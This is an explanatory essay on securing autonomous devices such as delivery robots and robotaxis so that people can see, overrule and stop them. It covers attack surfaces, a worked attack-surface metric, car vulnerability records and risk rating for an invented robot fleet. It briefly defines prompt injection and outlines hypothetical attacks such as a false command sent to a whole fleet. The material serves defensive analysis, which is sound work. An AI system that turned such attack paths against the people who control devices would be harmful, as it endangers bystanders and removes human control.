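# Securing autonomous devices so that people keep control of them

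## Autonomous devices, attack surfaces and human control

An autonomous device is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, inspection drones, hospital delivery robots and many robot vacuum cleaners. Most also exchange data with remote computers to download maps and software, report their location, and take orders from a phone or control room. Securing them therefore involves the usual work of computer security, such as checking identities and fixing software flaws. It also involves work that an office computer never needs, because an attacker who gets in may be able to move a heavy object among people. Two researchers showed this in 2015 when they interfered with the controls of a moving Jeep over the mobile network.

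Security researchers often argue that the more a machine does by itself, the more ways an attacker has to get in. The defences are all meant to preserve human control, which is the ability of authorised people to see what a device is doing, overrule it and stop it.

### The loop, and what connects to it

Most autonomous devices repeat one loop many times a second. Software uses sensor readings to estimate where the device is and what surrounds it, picks the next action, and sends commands to the motors and brakes. The device moves, the readings change, and the loop starts again. An error early in the loop carries through to the later steps. If the software mistakes a glass door for open space, a route planner that is working correctly will still steer the robot into the glass.

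As an invented but realistic example, a delivery company owns a fleet of 2,000 pavement delivery robots in one large city. Each robot is a wheeled box with a locked lid. It carries cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), a satellite-navigation receiver, wheel sensors, and a microphone and loudspeaker for talking to customers. It has three radio links: a mobile-network connection, a short-range link to the customer's phone, and Wi-Fi at the depot. The company runs the fleet server, the computers that send commands and updates to all the robots. A separate manufacturer builds the robots and writes their software. Forty remote operators supervise or steer the robots over the network from a control room.

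These outside parties act on the loop at different stages. A customer's phone app gives a robot its destination by placing an order, and later unlocks the lid. The fleet server assigns the job and can change the route, so it acts on the deciding stage. An operator watches through the cameras and can suggest a way round an obstacle or steer directly. A software update can change the most, since it can replace the programs that interpret the camera images, plan the route and drive the wheels on every robot in the fleet.

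Serve Robotics, a real company, works in much the same way. It had more than 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025, according to its annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*). Remote supervisors monitor the robots through mobile connections and streamed video, and help them at road crossings. Orders arrive through delivery platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash, and customers unlock the cargo bin with an app or a code on the robot's screen. At night the robots return to a depot for charging, maintenance and, when necessary, upgrades.

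Each operator in the invented fleet supervises fifty robots, and looking at them in turn would allow 72 seconds an hour for each. One real service, in Seoul, has fewer robots per operator. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), which relies on The Korea Times, reports that one operator there supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began. At 20 per operator, the invented fleet would need 100 operators. The Seoul robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human help. On a one-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8 percent is eight metres, about the width of a street. Rojas notes that interventions tend to cluster at crossings, building works and sudden obstacles, so much of the danger can lie in that short distance.

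### Automation, autonomy and the driving levels

Automation differs from autonomy, although advertising often confuses the two. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. Autonomy means adapting to situations that the designers never explicitly programmed. A robot that halts whenever something comes within half a metre is following a fixed rule, whereas one that finds scaffolding across the pavement and decides whether to wait, turn back or squeeze past is choosing among actions.

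Many machines combine automation with autonomy. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting drone that patrols a list of preset positions, which is automation, but also finds fires by itself, flies to them and sprays them.

Definitions of "autonomous" differ in how much human involvement they allow. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not fully autonomous if a person must approve or can veto the result. Abeywickrama and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an autonomous system makes and executes decisions "without full, direct human control". The looser definition suits delivery robots better, since nearly all of them have people standing by. However, Mayoral-Vilches warns that a buyer who believes a merely automated tool is autonomous may cut back supervision just when the tool meets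 something outside its programming. This argument rests mainly on software that tests computer systems for flaws, including a product whose maker advertised that it needed no human input while its own staff reviewed the findings before sending them out. The example is clear evidence of mislabelling, but it does not measure how much buyers actually reduce supervision.

A car's level of automation is usually specified using the six-level scale in *J3016* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The scale divides driving into tasks that a person or the system must do: steering, accelerating and braking; watching the road and responding to what appears there; and taking over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. Those conditions, which may be certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day, are called the system's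 operational design domain.

| Level | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road and responds | Takes over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
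| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Any a human driver could manage |

For somebody in the driver's seat, the most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. Between Levels 3 and 4, the duty to make the vehicle safe when something goes wrong passes from the person to the machine. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, without human help. The broader term for devices of all kinds is a safe state, which is the condition a device should fall back to when it cannot continue safely, such as stopped at the kerb.

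The levels record the roles that the designers intended, though people often misread them as grades of quality. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the international edition of the same text, points out that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The levels have no legal force of their own, and none of their criteria concerns security, so a Level 4 car with a badly protected update system is still a Level 4 car.

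The standard covers motor vehicles on roads, so it applies to pavement robots only by analogy. The invented robots come closest to Level 4, because each can stop safely in its own district without an operator. The standard's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving also carries over well, and the forty operators can do both. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks, and the vehicle continues to do all the driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the automated system. An attacker who took over the assistance channel could propose a bad path, but the robot's obstacle detection might still reject it. An attacker who took over the driving channel might be able to override that check.

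SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. SAE considers a vehicle that does to be "cooperative". This is a fair point for security, since an attacker can try to impersonate those parties. "Autonomous device" is still the more convenient term, as long as readers don't take it to mean a device that works alone.

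### Attack surfaces and flaws

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. It is easy to overlook points where an attacker can cause an effect without getting in. For example, nobody can log in to a robot through its satellite-navigation receiver, but false signals that look real can make the robot misjudge its position, so the receiver is part of the attack surface. The attack surface also includes the mobile connection, the depot Wi-Fi, the lid lock, the operators' workstations and the accounts of the engineers who prepare updates.

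A point on the attack surface is a place where an attacker could try to attack the device, and a vulnerability is a flaw there that the attacker could use. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that the manufacturer, the researcher who found it and the customers know they are discussing the same flaw. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is higher if, for instance, an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no login, and could seriously damage the system's data or operation. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

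Neither the number nor the score is evidence of an attack. Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller (2022) define an attack in *Glossary* as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's availability or integrity. A researcher can find a critical flaw in the robots' lid lock, report it and see it fixed without anyone having used it to steal a meal.

A message must pass two checks before it reaches the loop, and either check can fail on its own. Authentication checks that the message comes from its claimed sender, and authorisation checks that the sender is allowed to give this command to this device. Suppose a café's tablet tells the fleet server that an order is ready. The server first confirms that the message came from that café, then limits what the café can do. The café may open the lid of the robot waiting outside, but may not send that robot across town or open any other.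 Weak authentication could let a stranger pose as the café, while weak authorisation could let a customer with a genuine account open other people's deliveries.

### Seeing, overruling and stopping

Treating the parts of human control separately is useful because an operator can lose one and keep the others. If the video feed freezes, an operator may still be able to halt the robot but can't tell whether it is on a pavement or a tram line. If an attacker blocks commands but not the video, the operator can see what the robot is doing but can't change it. The operator also needs accurate data. A false position report that arrives on time may do more harm than a missing one, because a missing report at least raises suspicion.

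Overruling a device means replacing its choice with a person's, for example by sending the robot left around the scaffolding when its software has chosen to go right. Stopping a device is often no simpler. People can start, stop and override the firefighting drone's tasks from a ground station, but cutting its motors in mid-air would be a poor way to stop it. When its battery runs critically low, the drone flies back to its starting point or lands. The problem is milder for a delivery robot halfway over a crossing, but the nearest kerb is still a better safe state than its current position.

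The driving standard also treats overruling the system differently from stopping it. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must hand back control as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, SAE International allows the system to delay, so that it does not give up control before the vehicle has stopped safely or a driver is actually driving. If the user asks for a safe stop instead, the system is supposed to carry it out.

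Regulators have begun to want manufacturers to demonstrate that operators can step in. At a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, participants from six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear sites, aviation and railways, listed the evidence they would expect in a safety case for an inspection robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the list included guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed. Participants also named reduced situational awareness as a difficulty, meaning that people who mostly watch a machine lose track of what it is doing. These were expectations voiced at a meeting rather than test results.

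### Whose control?

The phrase "authorised people" doesn't specify who authorises them. Several parties may have good reasons to want control of a delivery robot, and their aims can conflict. The customer wants to open the lid and find the food inside. The delivery company wants its robots to keep moving with as few operators as possible. The manufacturer wants to send updates when it sees fit and learn from the robots' data. The city wants clear pavements and a way to close a street.

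Some of these conflicts are already visible. Serve Robotics lists its unproven plan to license video and lidar data as a business risk, and warns that privacy rules may restrict it. The robots' cameras also record passers-by who have not ordered anything and have no account. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes people kicking, beating and defacing delivery robots, which also collect large amounts of data. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco Robotics promotes its newest model as running autonomously instead of relying on remote human drivers. Using fewer remote drivers lowers costs, but may also leave fewer people able to notice when something is wrong.

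Regulation can also limit human control. DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, cites a European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles that lets a remote intervention operator carry out certain tasks of an on-board operator but not drive the vehicle. A company therefore could not use that role to let control-room staff steer such a car out of trouble.

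Bystanders have the least control over autonomous devices. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. In a statement that Rojas quotes, the company said that no remote operator was controlling the robot, and that a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in the man's path. The man could see what the robot was doing, but he had no stop button or other way to overrule it.

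Security technology can enforce a decision about who should have which power, but people have to reach that decision by other means. Some arrangements are also harder to secure against attack than others. Giving the police, the city and every passer-by a way to stop a delivery robot would make it more accountable, but a vandal or an attacker could use each new stop control to halt deliveries. Giving the power to one company avoids this risk but leaves everyone else dependent on the company's competence and goodwill.

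In the invented fleet, a customer can open the lid on their own order and nothing else. The forty operators can see, steer and stop the robots. The delivery company sets the routes, and the manufacturer supplies updates but has no authority to drive them. The city can order the company to keep its robots out of a street but has no direct link to them, so a police officer who wants one out of the road has to call the control room.

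## Does autonomy give attackers more ways in?

The argument that autonomy helps attackers has six premises:

1. A device that steers itself needs more sensors, and each one takes in signals from outside.
2. It runs more code, and more code contains more mistakes.
3. It relies on learned models, which get their behaviour from training examples instead of written rules, so nobody can check them fully by reading them.
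4. It depends on remote services for maps, jobs and updates.
5. It has the power to act, so an attacker who misleads it can move it.
6. Nobody is on hand to notice that something is wrong.

If all six hold, autonomy gives attackers more ways in and also makes each successful attack worse. These conclusions are separate, because a device could have fewer openings than before and still do more damage when an attacker finds one.

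In most designs, autonomy does add sensors. An operator can steer a delivery robot using cameras, but software usually needs lidar and satellite navigation as well. Autonomy very likely adds code too. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes self-driving software as increasingly reliant on open-source packages, other companies' components, AI models and third-party datasets, so people outside the manufacturer can introduce mistakes. But new code enlarges the attack surface only where it handles data from outside the device, because an attacker can do little with a mistake that no outside data can reach.

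Learned models give attackers a new way in, because an attacker may be able to mislead one without finding a programming mistake. In prompt injection, for example, a language model encounters text or speech during a task and wrongly treats it as an instruction.

A device doesn't have to be autonomous for an attacker to control what it does. The Jeep in the 2015 demonstration was an ordinary car, but the researchers could affect its driving because computers already helped control it, as they do in most modern cars. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) recounts that the researchers got in through the entertainment system, and that Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw.

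People who mostly watch a machine tend to lose track of it, which weakens the premise that autonomy removes a human safeguard. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, warns that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car can wear down a driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Much of the protection a person provides may therefore disappear when they switch from steering to supervising, well before anyone removes them altogether.

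Remote services are harder to generalize about, because a robot that someone steers from a control room needs its network link for the whole trip. Comparing designs requires a way to add up their entry points.

### Adding up the ways in

Manadhata and Wing (2005), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed one. The two computer scientists, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to tell whether one version of a program is more secure than another without counting programming mistakes or published vulnerability reports. They count the resources that an attacker could use to get data into the program or out of it. These are of three kinds:

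- Methods are the routines that accept or return data, such as the one that unlocks a robot's lid.
- Channels are the connections that lead to those routines, such as the mobile link.
- Data items are stored things, such as a settings file, that both the program and an attacker might read or change.

Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort that an attacker needs to use it. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privileges with which the routine runs, and the effort depends on the access rights that a caller must have. A routine that runs with full administrator rights and answers anybody therefore scores high. The same routine scores lower if only a logged-in engineer can call it. For a channel, the damage potential depends on its protocol, and for a data item on its type. The analyst adds up the ratios within each kind:

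attack surface = (Σ damage ÷ effort over methods, Σ damage ÷ effort over channels, Σ damage ÷ effort over data items)

The result is three separate numbers. If one program scores higher than another on methods but lower on data, the metric does not rank them, and the analyst has to decide whether methods or data matter more. Manadhata and Wing tried the approach on pairs of similar programs, including two file-transfer servers and two mail servers. They published a journal version under the same title (Manadhata and Wing, 2011).

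The table below applies the method to three versions of the invented delivery robot. In the hand-steered version, an operator drives each robot over the network for the whole trip. In the supervised version, the robot drives itself, but an operator can suggest a path or take over. In the fully autonomous version, nobody can drive the robot remotely, but the control room can order it to stop. The scores are also invented, and each is on a scale of 1 to 10.

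| Resource | Damage ÷ effort | Steered by hand | Supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving command | 9 ÷ 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Stop command (where separate) | 3 ÷ 3 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Path suggestion | 4 ÷ 4 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Job order | 4 ÷ 4 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Software update | 10 ÷ 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lid lock | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Methods, total** | | **6.0** | **8.0** | **5.0** |
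| Mobile link | 8 ÷ 4 with driving commands, 4 ÷ 4 without | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Customer's phone link | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Depot Wi-Fi | 5 ÷ 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sensors that feed the driving software | 6 ÷ 4 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Channels, total** | | **4.0** | **5.5** | **4.5** |
| Settings | 4 ÷ 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maps | 3 ÷ 3 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned models | 8 ÷ 8 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
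| Customers' delivery notes | 3 ÷ 2 | – | – | 1.5 |
| **Data, total** | | **1.0** | **3.0** | **4.5** |

The supervised robot scores higher than the hand-steered one on all three totals, because it has everything it needs to drive itself and still accepts driving commands from outside. The fully autonomous robot has the lowest total for methods, because it no longer accepts those commands. It has the highest total for data, partly because its software has to read the delivery notes that an operator would otherwise read. By these totals, adding some autonomy enlarges the attack surface, while full autonomy shifts part of it from methods to data.

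The reduction in ways to attack the robot depends on the company giving up remote driving completely. If it keeps the driving command for emergencies, the autonomous robot scores 7.0 for methods and 5.5 for channels, which is close to the supervised robot. The company may well want to keep the command so that somebody can move a robot stuck on a tram line.

Better protection of a single command can matter as much as the level of autonomy. If stronger authentication triples the effort of sending a false driving command, from 3 to 9, the supervised robot's total for methods falls from 8.0 to 6.0, which was the hand-steered robot's original total.

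Different invented scores would give a different order, so the table illustrates the argument but can't settle it. The metric suits network servers better than robots because it measures damage by computer privileges and doesn't account for the machine's weight. It also leaves out the person who might notice an attack and the number of machines one command can reach. A malicious update therefore scores the same whether it goes to one robot or all 2,000. Manadhata and Wing's idea that a larger attack surface makes an attack more likely is intuitive, but attackers also choose targets for money, publicity or revenge.

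### What the records of car flaws show

Public records of flaws partly show where the weak points are. Robots have their own vulnerability database, but public records contain far more entries for cars. In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) collected the automotive flaws listed between 2018 and September 2024 in the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of CVE records.

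The database has no simple list of car flaws, so the two researchers, from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, built one. They downloaded the records for each year and searched the descriptions, starting with 172 automotive keywords. Many results were irrelevant, so they refined the search to match "car" but not "card", and "Audi" but not "audio". They dropped keywords that found nothing, such as "Alfa Romeo". Researchers then read the remaining entries and removed stray ones, including one that described a web attack as a "vehicle" for reaching users. This left 1,663 vulnerabilities. They reread each description, followed its links if it was vague, and assigned the flaw to one of eight parts of the connected-car system.

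| Component | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to September) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 134 | 334 | 226 | 209 | 95 | 22 | 1 | 1,021 |
| External applications | 9 | 3 | 11 | 41 | 77 | 53 | 38 | 232 |
| Manufacturers' own development software | 10 | 8 | 23 | 17 | 15 | 41 | 41 | 155 |
| Telematics | 11 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 33 | 22 | 9 | 115 |
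| Electronic control units | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 20 | 59 |
| Infotainment | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 36 |
| Communication platform | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| Sensors | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| All | 175 | 363 | 295 | 297 | 239 | 174 | 117 | 1,660 |

The yearly counts add up to 1,660, three fewer than the published total. Telematics equipment records and transmits data about the car, and electronic control units are the small computers that run functions such as braking. External applications include phone apps, charging software, fleet-management systems, and the websites of car-rental firms and dealers.

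Reported chip flaws fell from 334 in 2019 to 22 in 2023, while reported flaws in external applications rose from 3 to 53. The fall is not good evidence that chips became safer. The 2019 peak came from many reports about chips from one supplier, Qualcomm. Chip makers also differ in how openly they report flaws, according to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026). A low count may mean only that a supplier published less, or described its flaws in words that a keyword search would miss.

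Basu and Staron report an overall decrease in automotive vulnerabilities, but this also depends on including those in the chips. Without them, the yearly total rises from 29 in 2019 to 152 in 2023, with 116 in the first nine months of 2024. The share of these remaining vulnerabilities found in external applications also rises, from 10 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2023. Qualcomm's reports therefore don't fully explain the shift towards software outside the car, although the number in external applications peaked at 77 in 2022.

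The types of mistake changed in the same direction. SQL injection is an old website problem in which a program runs an outsider's input as a database command. Records of it rose from 1 in 2019 to 40 in 2022, then fell to 18 in 2023. Records of the classic buffer overflow, a common memory error in chip software, fell from 51 in 2019 to 3 in 2023.

Sensors account for only 19 flaws, about one per cent of the total, but this is weak evidence against the premise that extra sensors give attackers extra ways in. The data cover only faulty software, and spoofing can work on a sensor whose software has no faults. The eight components also don't include a category for learned models, which autonomy adds too, so the data are weak evidence about those as well.

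Basu, Staron and three colleagues published a follow-up in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, covering 413 vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024. According to Öz, the main shares were 36.2 per cent in external applications, 23.5 per cent in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 per cent in telematics. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45 per cent had a high severity rating. Basu and colleagues found that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with earlier work on 2010 to 2019. Most of the flaws arose when programmers wrote the code or, less often, when they designed it.

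The earlier study's table lists 530 flaws for the same 33 months, while the follow-up lists 413. The two studies share a database and two authors, so this large difference shows how much the choice of what counts as automotive affects the numbers. The earlier table still shows the same broad pattern, with external applications making up 32 per cent of the flaws and chips 22 per cent.

The researchers also ran five scanning tools over 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicles or in developing them, and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that many programs share). This supports the premise that more code brings more mistakes, since one weak library can carry the same flaw into several products. But finding a vulnerable library in a project does not prove that any car runs it in a form an attacker could exploit, and the 20 projects may not represent the industry.

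Attackers are known to have exploited very few of the recorded flaws. Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw can enter the catalogue only after someone detects an attack. Still, Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean that every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to the driving controls. The study also can't establish what share of cars an attacker could take over.

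A serious failure in an external service doesn't have to involve the controls either. In December 2024, the industry learned that location data from around 800,000 electric cars made by Volkswagen and its sister brands had been openly accessible for several months, along with owners' contact details. The fault was in the cloud service that received the data, and gHale reports that the company fixed it before attackers used it. Anyone who found the data could have learned where an owner lived and when they were out, but could not have steered the car.

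### Connectivity or autonomy?

One objection to using these figures is that they concern connected cars, most of which have a human driver. A charging app can have a flaw whether or not the car steers itself. The engineering paper *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* (2026) attributes the growing attack surface of vehicles to complex software and external connectivity, such as phones that serve as car keys. On this view, the Gothenburg and Chalmers studies support the premise about remote services but have little to do with autonomy.

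The objection is largely right. A proper test would compare devices with similar network connections but different amounts of autonomy, and neither study does that. The records also reach back to 2018, when self-driving cars were rare and outside researchers had few chances to examine their software, so a low count for such software would be weak evidence either way. When a flaw is in a service that runs only on a company's own computers, the company often fixes it without creating a public record.

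In practice, though, the two usually come together, as they do in Serve's pavement robots. They also overlap in hardware. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that combine processors, communication interfaces and AI accelerators, the circuits that run learned models. When the part that handles outside communication shares a chip with the part that interprets camera images, engineers have to work to keep a flaw in one from affecting the other.

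A defender of the original argument can also drop the claim about the number of openings and argue from consequences instead. Suppose a flaw in the delivery company's fleet server lets an attacker send every robot to the same street. If people steered the robots, 2,000 drivers would see the strange destination, and at least some would ask about it. In the supervised fleet, the robots set off without this check. Each of the 40 operators then has to stop 50 robots, which takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds per robot. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the last robot could travel more than two kilometres in that time.

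This is a better argument than the one from counting flaws because it identifies what autonomy adds, which is that one false instruction can set many machines moving without further effort from the attacker. It still doesn't apply to every flaw, since a fault in the lid lock has much the same consequences at every level of autonomy. The harm also depends on choices unrelated to how clever the robot is, such as whether the server can command the whole fleet at once and whether an operator can stop fifty robots with one button.

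On-board decisions can also protect a device. When an attacker jams the mobile link, a remotely steered robot loses its driver, possibly in the middle of a road. A robot that can drive itself may still reach the kerb and wait there. Its obstacle detection may also keep it from following a false path. Autonomy makes the robot safer here because it relies less on outside help, but only if it can still judge its surroundings when that help is missing or false. A robot that steers itself but relies on a remote computer to recognise obstacles gains very little protection.

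The argument only partly supports the claim that autonomy gives attackers more ways in. The records support the premise about remote services well and the premise about code to some extent, but they can't be used to test the premises about sensors and learned models. Devices gained the power to act through computer control, and autonomy makes that power more dangerous mainly where one message can direct many devices. To reduce the attack surface, engineers would do better to look at what each device accepts from outside than at its level of automation.

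### Crashes avoided and attacks not measured

Another objection is that attacks are possible but matter less than the accidents that autonomy prevents. The best evidence for this comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. They were also in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, which is 55 fewer than the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

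Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The analysts took the rates for human drivers from police records in the areas where the cars operate, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most. They also raised the injury figure for human drivers to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They could not adjust for the time of day.

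An independent study by IIHS reached a similar conclusion. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

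These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary accidents on city streets, but they do not cover freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmark. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California took the company's cars off freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). None of these reports attributes the incidents to an attacker. But they show that cars with a good average record can still handle particular situations badly, and an attacker would look for those situations.

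Crash rates are not enough to judge how dangerous deliberate attacks are. Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million miles does not examine hijackings, but suppose that none succeeded. Under a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* trials probably has a true rate below 3 ÷ *n*, which here would mean fewer than one hijacking per 90 million miles. The rule works only if each mile carries the same small, independent risk, but an attacker can wait for a flaw, choose the moment and strike many cars together. A fleet that has never been hijacked could still be vulnerable to an attack through its update system.

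The size of the possible attack also matters. Waymo's figures imply about 20 fewer serious crashes for every 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives that far each year, and an attack on it would cause 1,000 serious crashes. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, it adds an expected 10 serious crashes a year, which is fewer than the fleet prevents. At 2 per cent the two numbers are equal, and above that the attack outweighs the benefit. Whether the fleet reduces serious crashes overall therefore depends on the probability of an attack, which no crash database contains.

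The objection is therefore a good reason not to ban driverless cars over the risk of hacking, but it does little to justify spending less on protecting them. Better security reduces the expected harm from attacks while keeping the benefits of safer driving, unless it makes the service so expensive or unreliable that people go back to driving themselves.

Other companies can't simply assume that Waymo's result applies to them, either. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other driverless-car companies do not publish how far their cars travel without a driver. For the hypothetical delivery robots, the calculation would also depend on what they replace. Replacing a van might prevent serious injuries, but replacing a courier who walks would prevent very few.

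## Deciding which attacks to deal with first

Nobody has good figures for how often attackers will target delivery robots, but the company still has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Carmakers decide this using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in the international standard ISO/SAE 21434. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval. ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles, but its steps also work for a pavement robot.

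TARA rates how hard an attack would be because the figures needed to estimate its likelihood are missing. Difficulty is only a rough substitute for likelihood, since an easy attack may still be rare if nobody has a reason to carry it out.

### From assets to a risk value

Analysts start by listing assets, which are objects that have value or contribute to value, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains. The delivery company's list would include the robots, their camera recordings and the fleet server's power to give orders. For each asset, the analysts describe the damage an attack could do and how the attack would come about. Two of the company's entries might be:

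- **Theft of one robot.** Someone standing beside a robot stops it from reporting its position and loads it into a van. The company loses the robot and the customer loses dinner.
- **False command to the fleet.** An attacker gets into the fleet server and orders all 2,000 robots off the kerb at once. Robots roll into traffic, and people may die.

The analysts then rate the impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The standard covers harm to road users, but a company can add its own losses, and must do so here to count the theft. The theft has a moderate financial impact, and the false command has a severe safety impact.

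Next, the analysts trace attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from an entry point to the damage. They rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same result, they normally use the rating of the easiest one. The standard's example matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
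|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values are ranks, so a 4 does not mean twice as much risk as a 2. Finally, the company chooses whether to avoid each risk, reduce it, share it (for example with an insurer) or retain it. Companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026).

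### Effort, CVSS or reachability

The standard leaves companies free to choose how they rate feasibility, and gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for the effort an attacker needs. Plausible scores for the two threats are:

| Factor | Theft of one robot | False command to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
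| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **26** |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The theft is therefore highly feasible and the false command hardly feasible at all.

Another approach uses the part of the CVSS score that measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

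E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on where the attacker has to be, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user has to take part. The theft needs physical access but is otherwise simple, so E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, which counts as very low. If the false command requires an ordinary staff account and a complex attack over the network, E is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62, which counts as low.

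The simplest approach considers only reachability. An attack over the network is rated high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The three approaches produce these risk values:

| Approach | Theft of one robot | False command to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker effort | 3 | 2 |
| CVSS | 1 | 3 |
| Reachability | 1 | 5 |

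With a threshold of 3, a company that rates attacks by effort would deal with the theft but not the false command, while one that uses CVSS or reachability would do the opposite.

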